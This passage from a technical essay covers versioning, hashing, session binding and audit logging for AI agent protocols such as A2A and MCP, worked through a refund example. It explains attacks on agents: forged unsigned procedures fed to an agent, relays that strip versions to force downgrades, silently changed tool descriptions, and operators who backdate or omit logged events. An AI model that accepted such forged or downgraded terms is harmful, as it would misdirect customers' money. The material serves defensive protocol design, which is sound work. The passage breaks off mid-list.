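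A message schema lists the fields in a message and the values each may take. In the refund procedure, a schema could reject an amount of "about 400" or a request without a serial number. It could not reject a payment that came before the customer's agent had accepted, because it applies to one message at a time.

For that, the shop needs a state machine, which lists the possible states of a session and the events that lead from one to the next. After an offer, the session might be in a state called "offered", which it can leave only when the customer accepts or refuses, or when 24 hours have passed. Hardman recommends state machines partly because they make errors easier to handle, since an agent that reports a problem can also name the state it has returned to. State machines can be short, and the Aries document includes one for noughts and crosses in fewer than 50 lines of code. Hardman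 found OpenAPI, the usual notation for web services, less suitable because it is designed for a client and a server and describes only the server's side, while two agents that deal as equals each need their own description.

Researchers on multi-agent systems worked on richer notations long before language models. From the 1990s on, a group in Barcelona developed electronic institutions, using a fish auction as the model. An electronic institution divides an interaction into "scenes" such as registration, bidding and payment. Each scene has its own state machine, and separate rules determine which roles may move between scenes. Agents take part through software that blocks forbidden messages.

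Commitment protocols, associated with Munindar Singh and Pınar Yolum, specify what the parties owe each other. A commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). After the shop's offer, it could be C(shop, customer, machine returned, €200 paid). Once the customer returns the machine, the shop owes the money unconditionally, and paying it settles the commitment. The agents can take any steps they like, as long as no commitment remains unsettled at the end. This suits an auditor who cares more about what the customer received than about the order of the messages.

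Singh also objected to how KQML and FIPA-ACL, two agent languages from the 1990s, defined a message's meaning by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Nobody outside an agent can check what it believes, whereas a commitment is public. The objection applies at least as much to language models.

With session types, which Kohei Honda introduced in 1993, a programmer declares the permitted order of messages, and a type checker compares the code with that declaration before anyone runs it. If the shop's payment routine could pay without an acceptance, the checker would reject the program. A type checker can't examine a language model this way, but it can examine the routine the model has to act through.

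These notations never became common in practice. Yuan and colleagues blame the rigidity of the early agent languages, which depended on hand-built vocabularies that took a lot of work to maintain. Current protocols focus more on the structure of messages than on their meaning. Of the 18 in their survey, at least 12 fully support message schemas, but only three (A2A, Agora and PXP) explicitly support asking what a message means. MCP has no explicit support for clarification, shared context or verification.

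Yuan and colleagues based their ratings mainly on specifications and stated design goals, so the ratings don't measure how well agents understand each other. Agora gets full marks for clarification, context and verification, but its agents still produced the weather document. Alice and Bob could have asked each other what "precipitation" covered, but neither noticed the term was unclear.

The shop should probably write the procedure in plain language and include a schema for the messages and a table of the permitted steps. However, these parts can contradict each other. If the text sets the limit at €250 and the schema accepts amounts up to €500, an auditor has to know which one counts. The document should specify in advance which part takes precedence, and the shop should publish all the parts together under a single identifier.

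### From a text to an identity

Once the text is final, the shop can give it an identity that doesn't depend on anyone's naming habits:

1. It puts the text in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same sequence of bytes.
2. It computes a content hash of those bytes with a function such as SHA-256.
3. It signs the hash, together with the name of the procedure and the date.
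4. It publishes the text, the hash and the signature.
5. It keeps the text available for as long as anyone might dispute a session that ran under it.

The first step matters because computers can write the same data in many ways. In JSON, a common format for structured data, {"limit": 250.0, "currency": "EUR"} and {"currency":"EUR","limit":250} have the same content but different hashes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), an internet specification, sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes numbers in one fixed way, so both examples become the second one. It does not change the characters inside quoted text, so a product name containing "é", which Unicode can encode in two ways, can still produce two different hashes.

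A document can't contain its own hash, since inserting the hash would change the document. *acdp 0.1.0*, a code library on docs.rs, shows how one protocol for sharing context between agents deals with this. The library leaves out the hash, the signature and several other fields, such as identifiers that a registry assigns later, then puts the rest of the record into the RFC 8785 form and applies SHA-256. Somebody could change an excluded field without changing the hash, so the shop must keep important information, such as the date on which a version takes effect, out of those fields.

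A hash also can't show who issued a text. Anyone can write a generous refund procedure, hash it correctly and send it to the shop's agent as the shop's own. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) rates this as a high risk in Agora, where documents spread between agents and databases without a signature that the recipient can trace to an issuer. It bases this rating on an analysis of Agora's design, not on an attack on a network. The hash removes part of the risk, because an attacker can't pass off a changed text under an existing hash. But an attacker can offer a new text with a new hash, and an agent that doesn't check signatures may accept it.

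Anbiaee and colleagues also warn that agents may accept the hash of an outdated document. After the shop replaces the €500 text, the old text still matches its hash, and the shop's signature on it remains valid. This is right for an archive, but it means a valid hash and signature don't show that a version is still in force.

Anyone can check a copy against the hash, so it doesn't matter where the copy comes from. The shop should keep copies in several places, since web addresses don't last. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing tools, found that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% within twelve weeks. Stored files break less easily than running services like these, but they may be needed for much longer than twelve weeks, since a customer may dispute a refund a year later.

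### Hashing the exact bytes or the content

A hash of the exact bytes is simple because nobody has to agree on any rules beforehand, and an auditor needs only the file. But the hash changes when a mail program converts the line endings or an editor removes a space at the end of a line. A hash of the normalised content can stay the same despite such changes, provided everyone normalises in the same way.

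Two hashes of the same text can differ if the text was altered before one of them was computed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a security scanner that stored a hash of every server description it had judged, after stripping the surrounding spaces. When Bharti later compared these with hashes of the raw descriptions, 34 of 781 descriptions appeared to have changed although they hadn't. In a refund dispute, each false mismatch would have looked like tampering.

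In the Agora paper, the agents Alice and Bob wrote their document with Markdown symbols for headings and lists, which Marro and colleagues replaced with ordinary typesetting to make it easier to read. Anyone who copies the text from the paper and hashes it will almost certainly get a different result from the agents, even though every word is the same.

Normalisation can also remove meaningful formatting. In Markdown, indentation can decide whether an exception belongs to the clause above it or stands alone, so a program that strips all indentation could give two different rules the same hash. For a procedure in prose, it is probably safest to store the exact file and hash its bytes. For JSON, which software often rewrites in transit, normalising with RFC 8785 before hashing makes more sense. In either case, the shop should record the method next to the hash.

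Neither kind of hash can show that two documents mean the same thing. In Agora's 100-agent network, groups of agents that had little contact sometimes developed similar documents independently. Each document had its own hash, and only a reader could have told whether they were equivalent.

### Documents that depend on other documents

Suppose the refund procedure excludes "items listed in our returns policy" and links to the policy on the shop's website. If the shop adds coffee machines to the list, the customer loses the right to a refund, but the procedure's hash stays the same because the link hasn't changed.

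The shop can prevent this by including the hash of the returns policy as well as the link. Any change to the policy then requires a new hash in the procedure, which gives the procedure itself a new hash. If the policy refers to a price list, it should include the price list's hash, and so on down the chain. The hash at the top then covers every document below it. Agora allows this by letting a document begin with the hash of another document and at least one address for it, although Marro and colleagues leave the best way of doing it to future work. Some references will remain outside the chain. The shop can't control consumer law, for example, but it can cite the law as it stood on a certain date and keep a copy.

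It is easy to forget that a procedure also depends on the tools its agents use. An MCP tool comes with a description that the model reads to decide whether and how to use it. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, points out that rewriting this description changes the behaviour of every agent that relies on it, but a comparison of the schemas shows no difference. If the refund procedure tells the shop's agent to use a certain payment tool, the procedure should therefore contain a hash of the tool's full definition, including the description.

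Even fixing a tool's version number doesn't fix what the tool does, because the number covers the package but not the outside services the package calls. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools began to give different responses, although their version numbers stayed fixed throughout.

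A tool can change while its description stays the same. One proposed check is to record the tool's responses while it is still trustworthy, then repeat a secret selection of the inputs before use and compare the results. In a test with an agent whose tools had changed in this way, corrupted tool output affected 15 of 16 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The agent's success rate was the same with or without the check, so an auditor looking only at completed tasks would have missed the corruption. The check can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while secretly copying the customer's data elsewhere.

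### How identities fail

A hash identifies a text only as long as nobody can produce a second text with the same hash. Marro and colleagues specified SHA-1, which no longer meets this condition. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. By 2020, other researchers could choose any two beginnings and calculate data to add to each so that the hashes matched, using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing power.

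In principle, a dishonest shop could use this method to prepare one procedure with a limit of €250 and another with a limit of €500, agree on one and later produce the other. The shop would have to create both texts together, because nobody has a practical way to find a second text that matches an existing SHA-1 hash. An outsider therefore couldn't replace a procedure that the shop had written honestly. The calculated blocks would also look like gibberish in a plain-text document, although a program might process the document anyway and an embedded image could hide them. But the party that drafts the text is often the one with a reason to cheat, and using SHA-256, for which nobody has found two texts with the same hash, takes practically no extra effort.

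Version labels fail much more easily, because an attacker can move one without breaking any cryptography. In March 2025, attackers gained control of tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that more than 23,000 software projects ran automatically through the code-hosting service GitHub. They moved existing version labels to malicious code, which printed passwords and access keys into the projects' logs. Projects that requested the program by label received the malicious code without changing anything, while projects that had pinned the hash of an earlier, clean version kept running that version. In March 2026, attackers did the same to more than 70 version labels of trivy-action, which runs a widely used security scanner. GitHub's hashes normally use SHA-1, an ageing hash function, but they still gave better protection than labels.

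Labels can also become unreliable without any attack. The Aries rules allow authors to publish clarifications without changing the version number, as long as the protocol's public interface stays the same. This is convenient for programmers, but clarifications often matter most in a dispute. If the shop clarifies that the €250 limit applies to the total per item rather than to each payment, the message format doesn't change, but two €200 payments for one item, which used to be allowed, now exceed the limit. The shop can keep a readable label such as "version 8" for conversation, but the record also needs the hash.

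The tools that agents use often change while keeping the same name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses between versions. The study classes 40.6% as having changed "silently", meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server had moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP has no way to notify users who had already installed it. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover.

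These percentages leave out the majority of servers, which had published only one version. About 21% of the whole registry had changed. "Silently" also covers a lot of harmless rewording, because a new description is enough to count. Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days and found slower change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description. Three quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

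Both studies measured the short text that introduces a server in the registry. They couldn't measure changes to the tool descriptions that models read, because the registry doesn't store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* examined the tools themselves and found that by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Those figures include announced changes, so it remains unclear how often tool descriptions change without notice. Users would rarely find out about such changes. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, the protocol doesn't identify tool definitions by hash, and current software doesn't alert users when a definition changes.

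### Showing everyone the same text

Hashes and signatures don't stop the shop from telling different people different things. It could sign a statement for the customer that version 8 is the €500 text, and another for the auditor that version 8 is the €250 text. Both signatures would be valid, and neither recipient would notice the conflict unless they compared the two statements.

A public append-only registry solves this, because they no longer have to make the comparison themselves. The shop enters each text's name, version and hash in a log that anyone can read. The log's keeper can add entries but can't change or remove them. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to detect fraudulent website certificates. The keeper doesn't have to be fully trustworthy, because readers can check its work.

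Suppose the log has four entries, with hashes h1 to h4. The keeper combines them in pairs, h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4), then computes a root R = H(h12, h34) and signs it. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the keeper provides h4 and h12. The customer's agent computes h3 from the shop's entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get R, and compares the result with the signed root. A change to any entry would change R. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

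The keeper could still maintain two logs and show them to different readers. Readers therefore need to compare the signed roots they receive, or rely on independent witnesses who sign a root only after checking that it extends the previous one.

Since 2019, the programming language Go has used a log like this to record the hash of each published version of a software package. If an author later moves a version label to different code, Go's tools by default detect that the hash doesn't match the log and block the download. The attack on tj-actions would have failed against users who had this protection and requested a version already in the log. With such a log, the shop's version 8 could no longer be one text for the customer and another for the auditor, because at most one would match the entry, and everyone could see a second entry for version 8.

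Some agent systems already have shared registries. *Chat protocol*, a page of Fetch.ai's developer documentation, describes one in which agents register their protocols in an "Almanac contract", along with a manifest that describes the messages and interactions. This makes the format of an exchange public. A limit of €250 or the need for a person's approval would be public only if the protocol's developers registered it too.

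A business can keep a procedure confidential by registering only its hash, but others may be able to work out the text if it is predictable. A competitor that knows the shop's standard wording but not the limit can hash the text with every plausible amount until the result matches the registered hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. It can reveal the number to an auditor later, much like the opening key in Kroll and colleagues' sealed envelope.

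## Tying a session to one version

By the afternoon of the refund, the shop has published two texts, each with its own hash. Neither text shows which one governed the session about the coffee machine, so the two agents have to settle that when they open the session and leave a record that neither can later deny or change without being noticed. Making that record is called binding.

### How two agents bind a session

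No agent standard prescribes the whole of the following exchange, but its parts are familiar from other security protocols:

1. The customer's agent sends its identity, a fresh random number and the hashes of the procedure versions it accepts.
2. The shop's agent chooses a version that both sides accept. It replies with its choice, its own identity and random number, the hashes of all the versions it accepts and a new session identifier. If the lists have nothing in common, no session opens.
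3. Each agent obtains the chosen text, checks it against the hash and verifies the shop's signature on it.
4. The shop's agent writes a short statement containing the parties, the session identifier, the procedure hash, the time and a hash of the opening messages. It signs the statement and sends it.
5. The customer's agent compares the statement with its own record of the opening, signs it too and sends it back.
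6. Every later message contains the hash of the statement and a running number, and its sender signs the whole message.

The random numbers make every opening different, so nobody can record one and reuse it another day. For the coffee machine, the statement could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Parties | The shop, through its refund agent; the buyer named on the order, through a shopping agent |
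| Session | R-7731 |
| Procedure | SHA-256 hash of the €500 text |
| Time | 13:50:04 UTC |
| Opening | SHA-256 hash of the messages in steps 1 and 2 |

This statement doesn't change when the shop publishes the €250 text at 14:00. The payment message at 14:05 contains the statement's hash, which leads the auditor to the €500 text and shows that the €400 refund was within the limit. This assumes that a version governs its sessions to the end. The bound text should specify whether it does or whether the shop may lower the limit during a session. The ten clauses of the €250 text don't cover this, so the shop should add an eleventh.

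Because the shop's agent signs first, the customer's agent holds a promise of the €500 limit and can delay signing until it knows whether it needs that promise. It could learn of the lower limit at 14:10, sign then and claim that it had agreed at 13:50. The statement should therefore lapse unless the shop's agent receives the second signature within, say, a minute. If the message carrying that signature gets lost, the customer's agent may treat the session as open when the shop's agent does not. To avoid this, the customer's agent can treat the session as open only after it receives a confirmation from the shop's agent that refers to the statement with both signatures.

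The time in the statement is only as reliable as the people who signed it. If one company runs both agents, or two operators cooperate, they can put a false time on the statement. An auditor may therefore also want the statement's hash to appear in a public log by a certain time, which makes the statement hard to backdate.

The statement's two signatures show that the customer's agent accepted the €500 text, but separate evidence is needed to show that the buyer had allowed it to accept anything. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, warns against merging claims about user authority, agent identity, session continuity and evidence of actions into a single token or session identifier, because the result can imply more authority than anyone granted.

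### Keeping outsiders from forcing an older version

Suppose last year's refund procedure let the customer's agent name any bank account for the payment, while the current ones send money only to the card used for the purchase. The shop still accepts last year's text from agents that haven't been updated. A thief who controls a relay between the two agents deletes the newer hashes from the customer's list. The shop's agent concludes that the customer's agent is outdated and chooses the old text, which makes the shop appear outdated to the customer's agent. The thief can then substitute a different bank account.

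TLS, the protocol that secures connections between browsers and websites, has to prevent the same kind of attack, because browsers and servers often support several versions of it. In TLS 1.3, the current version, which Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, specifies, the browser's first message contains a list of the versions it supports, and the server's reply contains its choice. Both sides then compute a hash over all the opening messages so far, joined end to end:

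transcript hash = H(M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ Mₙ)

The server signs this hash, together with some fixed text, using the signing key that belongs to its certificate. Each side also sends a "Finished" message with a code computed from the transcript hash and a secret the two have just agreed on. The browser hashes the version list it sent, and the server hashes the list it received. If an attacker has removed a version from the list in transit, the hashes differ, the checks fail and the connection ends. The attacker can't forge a signature that matches the browser's hash without the server's signing key.

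The last field of the refund agents' statement protects them in the same way. If the shop's agent hashes a list with one entry, the customer's agent finds that the list it sent had three and refuses to sign.

Attackers could sometimes get round this defence in TLS 1.2. The server's signature didn't cover the list of versions, and an attacker who steered both sides to weak encryption could sometimes forge the remaining checks. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but settles for 1.2 therefore writes the letters "DOWNGRD" and one further byte at the end of its random number, which the older signature usually does cover. A browser that supports 1.3 ends the connection if it finds this mark. The shop likewise needs a signed opening in every version of the procedure it still accepts. If last year's version lacked one, the thief could steer the agents to that version.

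Attackers can also exploit retries to force a downgrade. Browsers used to retry a failed connection with an older version. In 2014, researchers at Google published an attack called POODLE, in which the attacker interrupted connections until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, a version from the 1990s whose encryption the attacker could partly break. A transcript hash doesn't detect this, because the attacker doesn't alter the final, successful exchange. An agent whose opening fails should therefore not try again with a shorter list of versions, or should at least report the failed attempt in the new opening.

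Agents usually communicate over TLS, but it can't replace the agents' own signatures. TLS protects a single connection, and one session may use several. In many companies, a gateway decrypts the traffic before it reaches the agent. And once a connection is open, both ends hold the keys that protect its messages, so either end could have fabricated the record it later shows an auditor.

### Naming the version once, every time or both

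In the exchange described above, the agents sign for a version once, in the opening, and every later message refers to what they signed. A simpler design would name the version only in the opening. Another would skip the opening and put the version in each message.

| What happens | Opening only | Every message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening is missing from the record | No message has a known version | Not applicable, but no joint agreement exists either | The other party's copy of the statement can be checked against the hash in any message |
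| A later message is missing | The gap may go unnoticed | The gap may go unnoticed | The running numbers show a gap |
| Someone copies a message into another session | It may appear to fall under that session's version | It keeps its version, but the receiver may act on it twice | The statement's hash doesn't match, so the receiver rejects it |
| Several servers handle the session | Each needs access to shared session data | Each can work alone, but they may use different versions | Each needs the statement, which it can fetch and check by its hash |

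The last row matters most for the refund. A large shop might run its agent on three servers and update them one after another from 14:00. If only the opening states the version, a server that can't find the session's data may apply whatever text it loaded last. If each message states the version, a server that hasn't been updated could make the offer under the €500 text, and an updated one could send the payment under the €250 text. The log would then list two texts for one session without showing which one governed it. If the payment message has to refer to the signed statement, an updated server can detect that the older text still governs, and must either apply it or refuse to continue.

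Doing both adds little overhead. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, and a server needs to fetch the statement only once per session. It also makes sense to repeat the procedure hash in each message, so that if both parties lose the statement, the auditor still knows which version the sender named.

A network fault can make an agent send the same payment instruction twice within a session. The statement's hash doesn't prevent the receiver from acting on both copies, but the running number does if the receiver refuses any number it has already handled. Wire protocols may leave this check to the application. A2A lets agents use message identifiers to detect duplicates but doesn't require it, so the refund procedure should require it.

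### The version of the wire protocol

A log of the refund might contain the line "A2A-Version: 1.0", which gives the version of the wire protocol. The shop can change A2A and its refund procedure independently, so this line could stay the same when the shop replaces the €500 text with the €250 text. An auditor needs the wire protocol's version to decode the record, and needs the procedure hash to judge what the agents did.

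The refund may well involve two wire protocols. The customer's agent and the shop's agent exchange messages through A2A, and the shop's agent then calls a payment tool through MCP. The binding has to extend to the payment tool, because that tool sends the money.

### What MCP's move away from sessions leaves to applications

Until the revision of 28 July 2026, an MCP client began with a handshake in which it sent an "initialize" request with its protocol version. The server could respond with a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. This tied the client to the server instance that had issued the identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company that ran several instances had to send each client back to the same one and have the instances share a store of session data. The revision removed both the handshake and the session identifier. Each request now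 contains everything needed to process it, so an ordinary load balancer can send it to any instance.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility*, every request includes its protocol version, and the server accepts or rejects each request independently. A server that doesn't support the version returns an error listing the versions it does support. The client should then retry with one from the list, or tell the user that none is compatible. Clients can optionally get the supported versions beforehand by sending a "server/discover" request, which servers must support.

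In MCP, each message carries its protocol version, so two requests about the same refund can use different versions. This is usually harmless because both sides can read each version. The same design would work poorly for the refund limit.

MCP's version labels are also less exact than a hash. Each label is the date of the last incompatible change, and the project may still make compatible changes to the current version without changing the label. Only past versions marked "final" no longer change. If a dispute depended on the specification's exact wording, the label "2026-07-28" might not be enough to identify it.

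Clients that support both the old and the new design can fall back to the old one, much like the browsers' retries. If a server's answer to a new-style request isn't a recognised new-style error, the client may treat the server as old and begin the old handshake. A gateway that decrypts the traffic and replaces the server's answers could therefore push a client back to a 2025 version. The harm depends on what the older version lacks. A shop that knows its payment server is up to date can avoid the risk by turning off the old handshake in its client.

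Applications now have to group related requests themselves. The project suggests using handles. A tool returns an identifier, such as a "basket_id", and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. The maintainers find that this often works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the handles and combine them. This visibility also has a drawback for audits, since a model that handles two complaints at once might confuse their identifiers. A handle shows that calls belong together, but not which rules the parties agreed on.

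For the refund, ordinary code around the model should therefore attach the statement's hash to each payment request, and the payment server should reject any request without a valid hash. The shop could define this as an MCP extension. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back to MCP's basic behaviour or return an error, and a payment server should return an error.

Grouping calls matters even for a single payment. If the server needs a confirmation before it pays, it returns a request for input. The client then resends the original call with the answer and a block of data copied from the server's reply. A different instance may handle this second call. The record can therefore contain two calls for €400 on two machines when the shop paid only once, and an auditor who added them up would get €800. Recording the same payment number in both calls, next to the statement's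 hash, prevents this mistake.

The new revision also documents standard field names for trace context, a format that lets monitoring software follow a request from one system to the next. Traces help an auditor find related calls, but they aren't signed agreements, and many operators keep only a sample of them.

### How A2A declares versions and extensions

A2A 1.0 also requires clients to send the protocol version with every request, either as a header or as a request parameter, using only the first two parts of the number, such as "1.0". The agent must process the request under that version's rules or return an error. If the value is empty, the agent must assume version 0.3. A missing header therefore doesn't mean the latest version, as a developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation points out. A faulty relay that drops the header can thus turn a 1.0 request into a 0.3 request. An agent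 that supports only 1.0 will reject it, but one that supports both may process it under the older rules. The specification warns clients that need the latest features against automatic fallback, because they could lose functions without noticing.

In A2A, a client can read another agent's Agent Card before exchanging any messages with it. The card is a JSON document that lists the agent's identity, skills, addresses and supported protocol versions. Operators can convert the card to the RFC 8785 standard form and sign it, but A2A doesn't require them to. Clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

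A signed card can link the shop to the hash of its refund procedure, which helps with binding. But the card isn't itself a binding, because it shows what the shop's agent offers everyone, not what it agreed with this customer. The signature format also doesn't require a date, and clients may keep copies of cards for a while, so at 14:05 a customer's agent could still hold a correctly signed card that lists only the €500 text.

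The natural place for the refund procedure in A2A is an extension, which anyone can define and which can restrict the permitted messages or add states to a task. A2A's guide to extensions describes how agents activate one:

1. The shop's card lists the extension by its URI, a unique identifier that usually looks like a web address.
2. The customer's agent puts the URI in a header of each request for which it wants to use the extension.
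3. The shop's agent activates the extensions it supports and should list them in its response.

If the shop's agent doesn't support the requested version of an extension, it must not substitute another version. It should normally ignore the extension and continue without it, so a refund would proceed without any agreed limit. The shop can prevent this by marking the extension as required in its card, so that its agent has to return an error.

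The URI should include a version, and authors must create a new URI for a breaking change. Whether a lower refund limit is a breaking change is debatable, because all the old messages would still be valid. Including the procedure's hash in the URI avoids this question. The shop should publish the procedure's text at that URI, as the guide recommends for every extension.

A2UI, which lets agents send user interfaces, is a working example of an A2A extension with its version in the URI. The program that displays the interface also attaches a list of the versions it supports to each message it sends. The agent can use this list to see what the program can display, but unlike a signed statement, the list doesn't record what the two sides agreed.

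A2A also provides a task identifier, which marks one piece of work, and a context identifier, which can connect several tasks and messages. If a message includes a task and a context that don't belong together, the agent must reject it. The refund statement can use the context identifier as its session identifier. Both agents should store the signed statement themselves, because A2A doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps every message.

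### The requirements proposed to the IETF

MCP and A2A let applications define what two agents have agreed for the length of a session. *Requirements for Agent Session Establishment, Capability Negotiation, and Sessionless Interaction* (Feng, 2026) proposes general requirements for this. Feng wrote it as a contribution to the agentproto working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, so the IETF has not endorsed it. The third version is dated 20 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

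Feng defines a session as an association between exactly two authenticated parties. They must agree on their capabilities and the session's parameters before it opens, and both must be able to tell that it has opened. The identities, capabilities, parameters and acceptance decisions must be bound to the same session, and neither party may accept material replayed from another one. Feng deliberately leaves the binding method to implementers, who could use a token, a transcript hash or something else. The parameters could include a hash of the procedure, although the draft doesn't require one.

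Under these requirements, related messages form a session only if the parties explicitly open one. MCP calls that share a handle would therefore count as sessionless. They may still request a payment, but each call must contain or refer to enough information for the receiver to decide which authorization policy applies.

Either party may propose a new capability during a session, but it joins the agreement only after an explicit renegotiation that both accept. If a capability becomes unavailable, neither party may keep using it while they negotiate, and the other side must be able to see that it is gone. Permission for particular operations can also change during a session, but only explicitly. A change in capabilities must not change the meaning of an operation that a party has already accepted for processing.

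In the refund case, these rules would probably let the shop lower its limit without the customer's consent, but only if its agent told the customer's agent within the session before 14:05. Publishing the €250 text on the shop's website at 14:00 would not be enough. Since the shop's agent gave no such notice, the €400 payment falls under the old limit. A shop that wants to rule out even announced reductions has to say so in its procedure.

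Feng's draft of 18 August allowed the transfer of a session's state to someone else, provided the affected parties could see it. The 20 August version no longer allows another party to take over a place in an existing session. If a shop brings in a repair company, the shop remains responsible for its side of the session. If the repair company's agent is to deal with the customer directly, the two need their own session or separate sessionless messages, and the customer can't assume that the shop's terms carry over.

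The newer version also leaves audit mechanisms out of scope and suggests that a separate specification could cover them. It gives a good reason to make the record at the time of the agreement: "later processing cannot reconstruct a fact that was never made available".

*AGTP Session Protocol* (Hood, 2026), another individual draft, reached its second version on 30 October. Its first version distinguished bounded sessions, for transactions with a time limit, from persistent sessions, for agents that stay in contact over long periods. A refund fits the bounded kind. The shop might replace its refund procedure ten times during a persistent session, so the two agents would need a new signed statement for each refund.

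## Recording a session and checking it against the procedure

The statement both agents signed at 13:50 links session R-7731 to the €500 text. To check whether the agents followed that text, an auditor also needs a record of what they did and some assurance that nobody has altered it since.

### What the record has to contain

For the refund, the record should contain:

1. The signed opening statement, which includes the procedure's hash.
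2. Every message, with its sender, time, running number and signature. Questions and refusals belong in the record as much as offers do.
3. Every approval by a person, with the person's name, the time, the exact amount and what they saw when they approved it.
4. Every tool call, with the tool's name, the hash of its definition, the inputs and the result. Without these, the record would show that the shop's agent promised €400 but not that it paid.
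5. The exact model, its instructions and its settings, plus the version of any routine that ran in the model's place.

The last item rarely changes the verdict, since €400 exceeds a €250 limit whichever model made the payment. But if the shop later discovers that one version of a model misreads amounts, it can use this item to look up every session that ran on that version.

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft aimed at the IETF, proposes a general format for such records. A record lists messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events in order, and one signature covers all of it. The record must name the model and its provider. The draft defines no fields for the model's settings, the governing procedure or a person's approval. Operators may add their own fields, so the shop could include all three, but another company's software wouldn't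 recognize them.

The format suits a person working with a coding assistant better than two agents with different operators. It marks each message as "user" or "assistant", but "user" can mean either a person or another agent, and no dedicated field identifies the sender. Timestamps are optional for individual entries, although they would be needed to settle a dispute about a refund at 14:05.

### What MCP provides

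The shop's agent paid the €400 by calling a tool through MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients "log tool usage for audit purposes", but it doesn't specify what the log should contain.

MCP also has a feature called Logging, but it has never been an audit log. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows a server to send the client diagnostic messages, such as "Connection failed", with a severity level from "debug" to "emergency". Since July, the server may send them only if the client asks for them in its request, and the client decides whether to keep them. The messages must not contain personally identifying information, which is sensible for debugging but excludes the name of the buyer or of the employee who approved a payment.

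The July revision deprecated this feature. According to the Model Context Protocol release notes, it will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* explains that mature tools already do the job better and that the feature added work for every client and server. It suggests that local servers use ordinary error output instead, and offers OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data, as the other replacement. Both are outside MCP, and neither produces a signed record by itself. Auditors lose little unless an operator had built its audit trail on these messages.

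Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, criticises MCP for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is slightly overstated on tracing, because the July revision includes trace-context fields. But MCP still doesn't define an audit record, so the shop has to write one with its own software.

That software should record results as well as calls. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, if a connection breaks before the response arrives, the client can no longer retrieve it and must send the call again under a new request number. The shop's log would then contain a call for €400 without a result, and only the payment company's records could show whether that call had moved the money.

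### What a hash chain shows

The shop can easily edit a log that it keeps in an ordinary file. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the next one:

h₁ = H(entry₁)

hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Changing the fifth entry from €400 to €240 changes h₅ and every hash after it. But the shop can recompute the whole chain in a fraction of a second and sign the new version, so the chain protects only against changes made after someone outside the shop has received the latest hash. The shop could send the hash to the customer's agent or enter it in a public log.

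Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes a portable archive, or "bundle", that contains a session's log, a signature, the public key and a small program that verifies the chain. AIVS stands for Agentic Integrity Verification Standard. It computes each row's hash from seven fields:

row hash = SHA-256(row number : session : action type : tool name : cost : time : previous row hash)

The formula leaves out the action's inputs and outputs. The log stores them, but anyone could change the refund in the inputs from €400 to €240 and the chain would still verify, unless the shop had also entered the refund as the action's cost. Stone mentions that the hash doesn't cover outputs, which lets programs shorten long ones. But the draft also states that a change to any field is detectable, which is true only of the seven fields in the formula. Hashing the complete row would solve the problem. An optional feature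 of AIVS comes close by letting each new bundle include a hash of the entire previous archive.

Other features of AIVS offer little protection against a dishonest operator. The signature is optional, and the verification program comes in the same archive as the log, so a dishonest operator could supply a program that always reports success. An auditor should use a separate copy of the program. Stone acknowledges that the times are self-reported and that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain.

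A better formula would not solve the problem of omissions. Suppose the shop's agent promised at 13:55 to refund the delivery charge as well, and the shop never logged that message. The remaining entries would still form a valid chain. Stone's guarantee of completeness means that nobody has inserted or deleted rows since the shop created the bundle. It doesn't cover events that the shop never logged.

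### Records that both sides sign

When both agents sign and number their messages, the customer's agent has its own copy of the 13:55 promise, with the shop's signature on it. An auditor who obtains both logs can match them by message number and see which message is missing from the shop's. One unaltered log is enough to expose the omission, but the two operators could still agree to leave a message out of both.

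Signed messages also cover only what passes between the agents. The customer's agent doesn't see the payment call or an employee's approval inside the shop. The auditor needs another party to confirm those events, such as the payment company.

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, calls the underlying problem "my-log-versus-your-log" and proposes an exchange of signed statements about each important action. In the refund case, it would work as follows:

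1. The customer's agent signs a request that contains the terms, the shop's name, a random number and an expiry time.
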